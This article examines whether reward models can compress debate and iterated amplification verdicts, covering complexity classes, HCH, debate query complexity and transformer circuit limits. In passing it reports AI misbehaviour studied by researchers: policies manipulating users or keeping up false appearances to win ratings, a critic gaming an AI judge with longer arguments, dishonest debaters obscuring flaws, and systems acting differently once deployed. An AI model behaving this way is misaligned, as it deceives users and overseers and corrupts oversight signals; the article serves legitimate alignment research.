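# Computational limits on compressing debate and amplification verdicts into a reward model

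## Debate, amplification and the complexity classes used to describe them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system, the policy. Developers train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, so errors in the scores carry over to the policy. To train the reward model, people rate or compare outputs, and the model learns to predict their judgments. Debate and iterated amplification, both proposed in 2018, are meant to improve those judgments when an output is too complicated for a person to judge alone.

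Computer scientists have analysed debate and amplification using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations can, with the right help, settle questions that seem to require exponentially long computations. But the reward model that learns from such a judge has a fixed number of parameters and must return each score quickly, and it is far from clear how much of the judge's assisted ability it can reproduce.

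### From human judgments to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behavior that earned more reward. An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks like answering email or running a business have no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed learning the reward from a user's feedback. The user gives feedback on what the policy does, a network learns to predict that feedback, and the policy trains using the network's predictions as its reward.

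Using a reward model partly saves labor. A policy may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and nobody can comment on every move, but a network that has learned the user's preferences can. The approach also makes use of people's frequent ability to recognise a good result that they could not produce. Someone with no idea how to control a simulated robot can still see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and their scheme depends heavily on this assumption.

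The assumption fails on some of the tasks people would most like help with. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor tell whether someone else has done it well. One could wait to see how the economy grows, but learning from feedback that takes years is very slow. In practice developers use a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a policy that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A reward model can't fix this, because it only learns to predict human judgments. The judgments have to improve first, and both 2018 proposals try to improve them by giving the human judge help from AI.

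### The two procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system sees a question and states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as rewarding whoever said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, much too large to read, and the debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters choose their moves well, the result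 of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't rate the moves of two Go professionals can learn something from watching them play one game and counting the score.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and regard as an empirical matter. Because human time is expensive, they suggest training a reward model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it judge most of the debates. They argue that this model need not be as capable as the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and that developers can check it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. After training, the debating system can state its answer without holding a debate.

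Iterated amplification has no adversary. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert H and a model X that initially answers at random. H breaks a question into subquestions, gets X's answers to them, and combines these into an answer to the original question. They write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one human and several calls to the model. X then learns, by supervised learning, to give the team's answers on its own. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the results, and it generates most of the training data.

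At first X is no help, so H can answer only easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer sensibly, and X learns the answers to the harder questions in turn. As this repeats, the team of H and X stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from the team's answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have said, although it no longer uses the hierarchy of subquestions and may reach its answers in some quite different way. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained X directly on the team's answers, but for many important applications they expected that one would instead learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximize it.

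Leike and colleagues' own extension, recursive reward modeling, includes a reward model from the start. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take the user far too long, so earlier agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, and the user judges the draft using their reports. A reward model learns from these assisted judgments. Developers train the earlier agents the same way on their narrower tasks, and the new agent can then help evaluate an even harder task.

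### Six complexity classes

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how fast the computation it requires grows with the length n of its input. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as tractable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, does not. The complexity classes in this section are collections of yes-or-no problems.

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Whether a given number is prime is one of them.
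- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is whether a network of roads allows a round trip through every town exactly once. Known methods for finding such a trip can take exponential time, but checking a proposed one is quick.
- **The polynomial hierarchy** extends NP by stacking quantifiers. An NP problem asks whether there exists an x that passes some quick check. One level up, in the class Σ₂P, the problem is whether there exists an x such that, for every y, the pair passes. For instance: does a given circuit have a smaller equivalent? That is to ask whether there exists a smaller circuit that, for every input, gives the same output. Every further level adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for every".
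- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Which side wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is such a problem: a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory, though it may visit exponentially many positions.
- **EXP** contains the problems solvable in exponential time. An example is whether a given program stops within T steps, where the input states T as an ordinary numeral. A numeral of 30 digits is short, and the number of steps it stands for is astronomical.
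- **P/poly** contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. Nobody has to be able to work out what the circuits are. Take any list of whole numbers, even one that no program can compute, and ask whether the length of the input is on it. The problem is in P/poly, because each circuit needs only one hard-wired bit.

P/poly is unlike the other classes and is probably the most relevant to neural networks. A trained network that accepts inputs up to some length is in effect a circuit of fixed size, and its weights may store the results of a training computation that ran far longer than any single use of the network.

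Each of the first five classes contains the one before it. Most complexity theorists believe that all five are different, but they haven't proved it. They have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but nobody has ruled out that P equals PSPACE. Any claim that fast algorithms cannot solve a particular PSPACE problem therefore rests on a widely held conjecture.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

To connect debate to these classes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a statement and returns one bit. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so only the judge is computationally limited.

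If H has to answer the question q alone, it can handle problems in P. Now let one AI system supply a supporting argument x, so that H merely checks the pair (q, x). The system can win exactly when a convincing x exists, and this is the definition of NP. Irving and colleagues compare this case to ordinary reinforcement learning with a human evaluator. Next add an opponent. Alice picks x, trying to get a "yes", and Bob, who has seen x, picks y, trying to get a "no". Alice has a winning move exactly when

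∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which puts the problem in Σ₂P. Alice's moves play the part of "there exists", because she needs only one good option, and Bob's play the part of "for every", because Alice's choice must survive anything he might say. Each extra turn adds a quantifier, so a debate with a fixed number of turns reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Debate reaches PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play over polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) with polynomially many quantifiers and a quick check at the end. This formula can be treated as a game between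 Alice and Bob. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false, so the winner under optimal play reveals the answer. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can work out who wins such a game by searching it one line of play at a time, which gives the slogan DEBATE = PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unbounded provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

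Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ illustrates the theorem. Testing every number would take about 10³⁰ tests, and the faster method that Irving and colleagues cite still takes time exponential in the number of digits. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after a hundred rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge needs to do only some addition and subtraction and one primality test. If Alice is honest, she cannot lose, because every count she states is correct.

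To know which half is false, Bob must in general be able to count primes over enormous ranges. Checking takes little computation because the protocol leaves all the hard computation to the debaters, who the theorem assumes have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, reduce the judge's share of the work further, measuring it by how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their basic protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob either accepts or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's bits, which comes to log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The same method applies to the judge's own computation, which Alice writes out so that Bob can point to a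 faulty step. Using it, they prove that a judge who reads a number of bits logarithmic in the input length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by allowing separate machinery for each input length, as P/poly does for P. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls that assumption too strong, and when debaters are computationally bounded, a dishonest one may produce an argument that an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute.

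### HCH and the results for amplification

The idealized counterpart of amplification is HCH, a recursive abbreviation that Paul Christiano coined for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This is equivalent to a tree in which a human consults copies of the same human, each of whom consults further copies. If amplification training made X match Amplify^H(X) on every question, X would give HCH's answers.

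Irving and colleagues place amplification in PSPACE alongside debate, reasoning that PSPACE is also the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. In 2020, Evan Hubinger examined the matter more closely in a post that catalogued alignment proposals by complexity class and in its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Weak HCH limits questions and answers to plain text of manageable length, while strong HCH also allows them to contain pointers to texts too long to write out.

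Hubinger assumes a human who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and who can question the model during training. He also assumes that training and the resulting model can be arbitrarily powerful. A training proposal "accesses" a class C if, for every problem in C, the human has some strategy such that any model with the best possible score under the proposal's training objective answers every instance of the problem correctly. The human need not be able to verify the answers, but can infer that they are right if the model is optimal. The definition puts no limit on how long the model computes, and the strategy may differ from problem to problem, as the judge does in the debate theorem. All the results on his list are lower bounds.

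His first proof for weak HCH showed that it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. Take a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that solves the problem within that limit. The human receives a question containing a full snapshot of the machine, including its tape. If the machine has halted, the human reports the result. Otherwise the human works out the next snapshot, which is easy, and passes it to the model as a new question. An optimal model must agree with the human's answer on every question, so by induction on the number of remaining steps, it must give the machine's final result. The memory limit is needed because the snapshot has to fit inside a question.

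A machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, making a snapshot too long to fit in a question. In the follow-up, Hubinger, with help from Sam Eisenstat, replaced snapshots with questions about single facts: the machine's state after i steps, the symbol it is reading, and the symbol j cells away from that position. A human can answer any such question about step i from two or three answers about step i − 1, and can answer questions about step 0 directly. Although i may be exponentially large, it has only polynomially many digits, so every question stays short. The human begins by asking for the state at a step late enough that the machine must have halted. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP. This doesn't contradict Irving and colleagues, because their recursion stops at polynomial depth, while Hubinger's goes one level deeper for every step of the machine and can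 become exponentially deep. With pointers, strong HCH accesses every problem that an algorithm can decide.

Leike and colleagues compared plain reward modeling, in which the agent proposes a solution and the user checks it, to NP, and suggested that each further level of recursion adds a quantifier. Hubinger later shows that recursive reward modeling can also reach PSPACE, and then EXP, if the user scores each answer by how close it is to the answer the user would have given with the model's help. The highest-scoring answer is then the amplified human's answer, so the proofs for amplification also apply.

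### What the class results leave open

Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments are analogies, and that they do not expect tractable learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. They draw a more modest lesson from the theorem, which is that weak human supervision need not limit what AI systems learn. What the systems learn would then depend on the models' capacity and on how well developers can train them.

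The reward model is usually meant to take little compute to run, but the computation it must perform in theory depends on its input. When it stands in for a debate judge and reads a finished debate, it has to imitate a polynomial-time computation. In Hubinger's argument for recursive reward modeling, the optimal reward model sees only a question and a proposed answer, without a debate or tree of subquestions, and must score the right answer above the wrong one for any problem in EXP. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this on all inputs, because P is provably smaller than EXP. Researchers disagree about whether a safety argument that relies on an unreachable optimum is worth much for the systems developers can build.

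Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticise debate theory for mostly studying the game with a known judge and neglecting debate's role as a way of training models. Training may not find a debater's winning strategy even when one exists. They also doubt that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, since all physical computers appear to have the same limits on efficient computation. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. If so, a reward model might only need to be right about the questions that come up in practice, rather than all possible questions. How much weaker that requirement is depends on which questions come up.

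Leike and colleagues describe the same gap without using complexity theory. They observe that a correct reward function trivially exists whenever acceptable behavior is possible, because the function can give reward if and only if the agent's history so far is in the set of acceptable histories. They add that in practice one has to ask whether the reward model has the capacity to represent that function, whether it can learn the function from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and whether a policy trained on the result will behave closely enough to what was wanted.

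## Three different verdicts a reward model can be trained to predict

The capacity a reward model needs depends on its input. A network that receives a question, a proposed answer and the full text of a debate has a much easier task than one that receives only the question and answer, even if developers train both on the same judge's decisions.

### The three functions

Suppose two debaters make statements s = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) about a proposed answer a to a question q. The **transcript verdict** is the judge's decision after the debate, a function J(q, a, s) that returns 1 if the debater defending a has won and 0 otherwise. All the judge's evidence is in the input, so computing J takes about as much work as reading the debate and thinking it over. The complexity results assume that J runs in polynomial time.

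The **one-step verdict**, which comes from amplification, is the answer the human gives to q after a fixed number of calls to the current model X. If a developer wants a score for a proposed answer, the human can rate it with the same number of calls. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X, and between 3 and 10 to a network standing in for the human. Because the verdict depends on X, the function that a network must learn to predict it changes whenever X does.

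The **full-tree verdict** takes only q and a as input. For debate, it is the function V with

V(q, a) = 1 exactly when ∃s₀ ∀s₁ ∃s₂ … J(q, a, s) = 1.

V returns 1 if the debater defending a can win no matter what the opponent says. The obvious way to compute V is to go through every possible debate. With b possible statements per turn and n turns, there are bⁿ debates, so 20 turns with ten options each give 10²⁰ debates. For amplification, the full-tree verdict is the answer at the root of the HCH tree.

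Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use. They write S for a simulated human judge who decides who won a debate, and M for a computation that would construct every possible breakdown of a claim into subclaims, follow each one to maximum depth and call the judge at every leaf. M would take too much computation to run, so they want debate to reach nearly the same outputs without running it.

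The hardness results concern only V. The theorem that debate decides PSPACE is proved by choosing a polynomial-time J whose V solves the given problem, so J stays easy to compute. The one-step verdict is also easy: if X runs in polynomial time, so does making a fixed number of calls to X and combining the replies. The argument that a reward model can't reproduce these verdicts because PSPACE is too large therefore applies only to V. A polynomial-time judge may still be too slow or too large for a particular network to imitate, but a moderately larger network can overcome this.

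Developers could run a real debate for each training example, record who won, and train the reward model to predict the winner from q and a alone. Real debaters play imperfectly, so the best possible prediction is how often these particular debaters would win when defending a. This equals V only if they play optimally. It also takes much less computation than V, since one could estimate it by running the debate a few times. Still, a network that predicts it from q and a must either do the debaters' work as well as the judge's when computing a single score, or find a shortcut.

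### Counting primes, with and without the debate

The prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues quantifies the difference between J and V. In a version small enough to play by hand, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16. The table *Number of primes ≤ 2ⁿ* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists 4 primes up to 8 and 6 up to 16, so her total is one too high.

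Alice's total is one too high, so at each halving she must overstate the count for one half, though she can choose which. She first says truthfully that the lower half contains 4 primes, which commits her to 3 between 9 and 16. Bob knows that only 11 and 13 are prime there, so he picks the upper half. Alice says there are 2 primes from 9 to 12, leaving 1 from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12. She says there is 1 prime in {9, 10} and 1 in {11, 12}, and Bob picks {9, 10}. Alice must now call one of these two numbers prime, and she chooses 9. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Alice loses.

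There are roughly 4.26 × 10¹⁷ primes below 2⁶⁴ (about 1.84 × 10¹⁹). I interpolated this estimate from two counts. OEIS's *Number of primes less than n·10¹⁹* gives 234,057,667,276,344,607 primes below 10¹⁹ and 460,637,655,126,005,490 below 2 × 10¹⁹. A debate over the exact count takes 64 rounds, each halving the range, until one number remains. In each round Alice states one count, which fits in 64 bits, and Bob answers with one bit. Bob's 64 bits give the disputed number in binary. The full debate takes up about half a kilobyte. To decide it, the judge does 64 subtractions and tests one number for primality, which a laptop can do in far less than a second.

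A model that sees only the question and an 18-digit claimed count gets none of this help. Testing each number in turn would take more than 10¹⁹ tests. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, or 4.3 billion steps when n is 64. A computer can run that many steps, but a network that must return a score in one quick pass cannot be expected to. The gap widens very fast as n grows. The last column of the following table ignores constant factors.

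| Count primes below | Rounds of debate | Maximum length of the debate | Steps to count without a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³² | 32 | 1,088 bits | 65,536 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 4,224 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 2¹²⁸ | 128 | 16,640 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 66,048 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Scoring a claimed count is nearly as hard as producing one. If a scorer could reliably tell whether a claimed count was too high, anyone could use it to find the true count below 2⁶⁴ in at most 64 guesses, by bisection. The network could store the answer to a single famous question in its weights, but it can't store a separate answer for each of the 10¹⁹ or so possible upper limits below 2⁶⁴.

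### Stand-ins for the judge and the human

Irving and colleagues' claim that a reward model can be less capable than the debaters applies to the transcript verdict. They also expected such a model to need less training data. They based both views on the premise that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

The premise is obviously true for counting primes, and the experiment in Irving and colleagues' paper shows a similar gap in compute. Two programs, the debaters, are given an image of a handwritten digit. They commit to different labels and take turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge, which receives no other part of the image. The judge is a small network trained beforehand on random sets of six pixels, and it decides a finished game in a single run. To choose each move, a debater searches 10,000 continuations and runs the judge at the end of each, so playing one game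 takes about 60,000 runs of the judge. Searching every possible game on an image with 100 nonzero pixels would take about 860 billion runs. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels, although it had never been trained on debates.

The premise is less secure with human judges. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because they already believe its conclusion is false. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still decide PSPACE problems, but a real person might make more mistakes, and a network trained on that person's decisions would learn to make them too. AI judges also have weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to persuade an AI judge. In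 early runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favored long arguments. So judging a debate may take little computation and still be hard to do well, particularly when the debaters are learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In amplification, a second model stands in for the human by imitating them. Christiano and colleagues call this model the "human predictor" and write it as H′. It learns from records of the form (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which contain the question, each subquestion with X's reply, and the final answer. When H′ replaces the human, X still answers the subquestions.

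One of their tasks gives X a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a list to another, and asks where item x ends up after 40 applications. The human asks X where x is after 20 applications, asks where that item is after another 20, and reports the second answer. H′ therefore has to learn to halve the number of applications and use the first answer in the second question. H′ is never given the whole permutation. X has to work out where items are after 20 applications, which is much harder. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than X, and in their experiments, where a hand-coded program stood in for the human, tens of thousands of examples were enough. But they had to keep updating H′ during training because X's answers kept changing.

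Irving and colleagues divide the human's part further, into a Questioner that produces subquestions and a Checker that gives the final answer after reading the subquestions and the replies to them. They compare the Checker to a debate judge, since both see the intermediate work before deciding. X has to give the Checker's answer from the question alone.

In each round, this requires X to do in one run what previously took 3 to 10 runs plus the Questioner's and Checker's work. That is a modest compression, but the rounds build on each other. If each question leads to five subquestions, a tree ten levels deep has almost ten million leaves, while X's number of parameters stays the same.

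### How little of a debate the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how few bits a judge can read and still reach the transcript verdict. In their setup, two provers debate the value of a yes-or-no function f on an n-bit input x. They take turns writing bits, one trying to show that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1. The judge follows a fixed procedure that reads bits of x or of the transcript one at a time, may use the bits already read to choose the next one, and announces a result after at most ℓ bits. The *debate query complexity* DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which some such protocol lets the honest prover always win. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward it.

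Their main tool is the cross-examination lemma. Suppose f already has a debate in which a circuit of m gates can compute the judge's decision. Then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3.

The provers hold the original debate and then run the basic protocol on the judge's circuit, with Bob pointing to a faulty gate. If the judge would have ruled against Alice, she can show a favorable result only by falsifying at least one gate.

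In the prime example, suppose the judge's subtractions and primality test fit in a circuit of 100 million gates. The judge would read 30 bits under cross-examination, but the transcript would grow from half a kilobyte to more than 12 megabytes because Alice has to write out the judge's arithmetic.

It takes little more work to show that PSPACE/poly equals the class of functions with logarithmic query complexity. Any problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate with a polynomial-size judge circuit. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n, so the lemma shows that the problem has logarithmic query complexity. For the converse, a judge who reads a · log₂ n bits in each run can reach only about nᵃ different positions across all possible runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the provers can skip the rounds the judge never reads, which shortens the debate to polynomial length.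 A polynomial-size look-up table can then replace the judge.

The same counting gives a lower bound of log₂ n reads when f depends on every bit of its input, because the judge must be able to reach all n bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by at most about three reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is the lower bound, log₂ of a million. The number of queries the lemma proves sufficient depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and is 43 if the circuit has n² gates (a trillion here). This hardly affects their point, because a person can check 43 bits as easily as 20. A network that only has to follow a pointer and check one logic gate can also be very small, so network size is no obstacle to predicting transcript verdicts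 in this setting.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether query complexity stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power. Cross-examination also requires both debaters to know the judge's circuit, and nobody can write down a human judge's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens with opaque judges, in which they include large language models.

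### What a score costs

A reward model that predicts transcript verdicts can be small and fast, but someone has to run a debate for every output it scores. A reward model that reads only the question and the answer returns its score immediately, but to be right it must compute the full-tree verdict. Reinforcement learning requires scoring many outputs, so developers have a strong reason to prefer the second kind.

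Recent experiments suggest that running debates during training is computationally practical, at least when the debates are short. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary setup, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the share of favorable votes became the reward. In the debate setup, a second copy of the model being trained first reasoned privately and wrote a critique of at most 150 words, and the judge voted eight times on the solution and critique together. The extra computation per score therefore went mainly to generating the critic's reasoning and critique. Training also took more steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because half of each batch was used to train the critic. With debate, accuracy held up as training continued, whereas without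 the critiques it eventually fell even as the reward kept rising.

A single critique may provide most of a debate's benefit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how well weak judges labeled answers to programming and logic problems, and found that removing the rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. They measured label quality without training a policy on the labels, and they caution that rebuttals might still matter during training. A single flaw could also be enough to make an answer to one of their problems wrong, and a critic can state such a flaw, like an input on which a program fails, in a sentence or two. The prime debate needs all 64 rounds because no single statement of that kind would expose a false total.

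Scoring without a debate can also work sometimes. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic to label solutions as correct or incorrect, and it did reasonably well on problems outside its training set. The model could therefore learn to judge solutions to mathematics problems of that difficulty. But the critic was as large as the policy, and it learned from known correct answers, which developers don't have in the cases where they would want to use debate.

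The policy faces much the same demand in deployment, because the 2018 proposal drops the debate after training. The policy then sees only the question q and must produce an answer a with V(q, a) = 1. For example, if asked how many primes there are below 2⁶⁴, it must state the number directly.

In theory this adds nothing to what the debate already required. Alice must know the correct total before the debate begins, and the theorem gives her unlimited computing power to find it. The reward model doesn't have unlimited computing power, since the reason for using a separate predictor was that it could be less capable than the debaters. For real systems the comparison is less clear. Irving and colleagues consider it possible that playing the debate game takes *more* capacity than knowing the answer, which would make answering easier than debating. A debater might also notice the flaw in its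 own answer only after an opponent points it out, and would then do worse alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that systems could simulate debates at test time to strengthen their answers, which would bring back some of the computation.

Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates after deployment, because a system that was honest in training may change its behavior in use. Every answer and action of the AI research agent is debated, and developers retrain the models on the results at regular intervals. When the agent delivers a finished research paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This plan requires running debates for as long as the agent is in use.

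## Whether a fixed-size network can represent the verdict

The standard argument that no practical network can compute the full-tree verdict V has three premises. The first is that optimal debate can settle PSPACE-complete problems, which are the hardest in PSPACE because every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into them. The second is that polynomial-size networks compute only functions in P/poly. The third is that P/poly does not contain all of PSPACE. The first two are proven, and most complexity theorists believe the third.

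### Two theorems and a conjecture

In the debate theorem, which is the first premise, the mathematician chooses the judge, so the theorem doesn't imply that V is hard for a given human judge. V is trivial, for example, if the judge always sides with the first speaker. But a person who can follow instructions can check whether a finished exchange satisfies a formula, and V is as hard as anything in PSPACE for questions that can be judged this way. A reward model that must handle every question its judge could decide must also handle these.

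The second premise holds for any architecture. A network adds and multiplies numbers of limited precision and applies a few simple functions to them, and a small circuit of logic gates can do each of these operations. If the network performs polynomially many operations on numbers with polynomially many digits, a polynomial-size circuit can compute the whole network, with the weights built in as constants.

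The main evidence for the third premise is a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 and Michael Sipser strengthened. If polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, Σ₂P. A question with ten alternating "there exists" and "for every" quantifiers would then have an equivalent with only two. Since PSPACE contains NP, polynomial-size circuits for PSPACE would cause the same collapse. Most complexity theorists think the collapse very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

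The proof in *Separating Circuits* (2021) uses SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A small circuit that decides SAT can also be used to find such an assignment, by setting each variable in turn to true and switching it to false if the rest of the formula can no longer be satisfied. If SAT has small circuits, a claim of the form "for every x there exists a y that passes a quick check" is therefore equivalent to "there exists a circuit that, for every x, produces a y that passes". This swaps the two quantifiers, and repeating the swap lets neighbouring quantifiers merge until two are left.

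The same idea applies to debate. Suppose the debaters write one bit at a time, and some polynomial-size network N could compute the winner of any unfinished debate under best play. Alice could open by writing down N's weights. Bob would reply by naming a position where N is inconsistent, for example one that it scores as won for the player about to move although it scores both of that player's moves as losing. He could also name a finished debate where N's output differs from the judge's decision J. The judge can check either complaint with at most three runs of N. If Bob has no valid complaint, then N is correct about every position, by induction backwards from the end of the debate, and the judge can read the verdict off N. A small enough reward model for V would therefore, in theory, let two statements replace a debate of any number of rounds, and PSPACE would equal Σ₂P.

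Ravi Kannan proved a weaker limit in 1982 without assuming any conjecture. For every fixed k, some problem in Σ₂P has no circuits of size nᵏ. Every problem in Σ₂P is the full-tree verdict of a debate with two statements. So if a developer lets networks grow only as n³, or even as n¹⁰⁰, then for some polynomial-time judge, networks of that size cannot reproduce every full-tree verdict. However, the hard problem depends on k, and a network that grows as a higher power of n may solve it. Proving the third premise would require a single problem that has no circuits of size nᵏ for any k.

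For PSPACE, a counting argument is enough. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) describes each circuit of size s with s·log s bits, so there are at most 2^(s·log s) such circuits. The first s·log s + 1 inputs have twice that many possible patterns of answers, so the circuits together miss at least half of the patterns. An algorithm can go through the patterns one at a time, test each against every circuit, and answer according to the first pattern that no circuit produces. This takes exponential time, but only polynomial memory when s is nᵏ.

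Placing the problem in Σ₂P is harder, and Kannan did it by considering two cases. If NP lacks polynomial-size circuits, SAT is hard enough; otherwise, the polynomial hierarchy collapses and brings a hard problem from a higher level down to Σ₂P. The proof doesn't show which case holds. *Consistency of circuit lower bounds with bounded theories* (2019) points out that results of this kind establish hardness only at infinitely many input lengths, which need not include the lengths of interest. The PSPACE construction avoids this limitation because it works at every sufficiently large length.

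### What one forward pass can compute

Much sharper limits are known for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text uses attention to take a weighted average of information from other positions, then processes the result separately. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore compares transformers to circuits of constant depth, where depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

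- **AC⁰** contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

TC⁰ circuits can tell whether a long input contains an odd number of 1s, but AC⁰ circuits cannot, because they lack the majority gates that let a shallow circuit count. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) uses this difference to study networks that play Nim.

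William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the central result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). TC⁰ circuits can simulate one forward pass (a single run from input to output) of a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a precision of order log n bits, where n is the number of input positions. Logarithmic precision is a natural choice because distinguishing n positions takes log n bits. The hardest part of the simulation is adding n numbers for an attention average, which majority gates can do at constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, stacking their circuits keeps the total depth constant. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

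The word *uniform* in that title means that one simple algorithm can write out the circuit for every input length. Uniformity gives an unconditional limit for TC⁰, because uniform TC⁰ lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and the space hierarchy theorem shows that L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) states that anything outside uniform TC⁰ is also beyond logarithmic-precision transformers. So one forward pass of a uniform family provably cannot decide all of PSPACE.

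A fixed-size network fails, for example, at deciding whether a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … is true. This problem is PSPACE-complete even when the translations from other problems may use only logarithmic memory. If it were in L, all of PSPACE would be too, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out. The network therefore cannot represent the full-tree verdict, even when the judge only evaluates a formula at the end of the debate. This proves that errors exist, but not how common they are.

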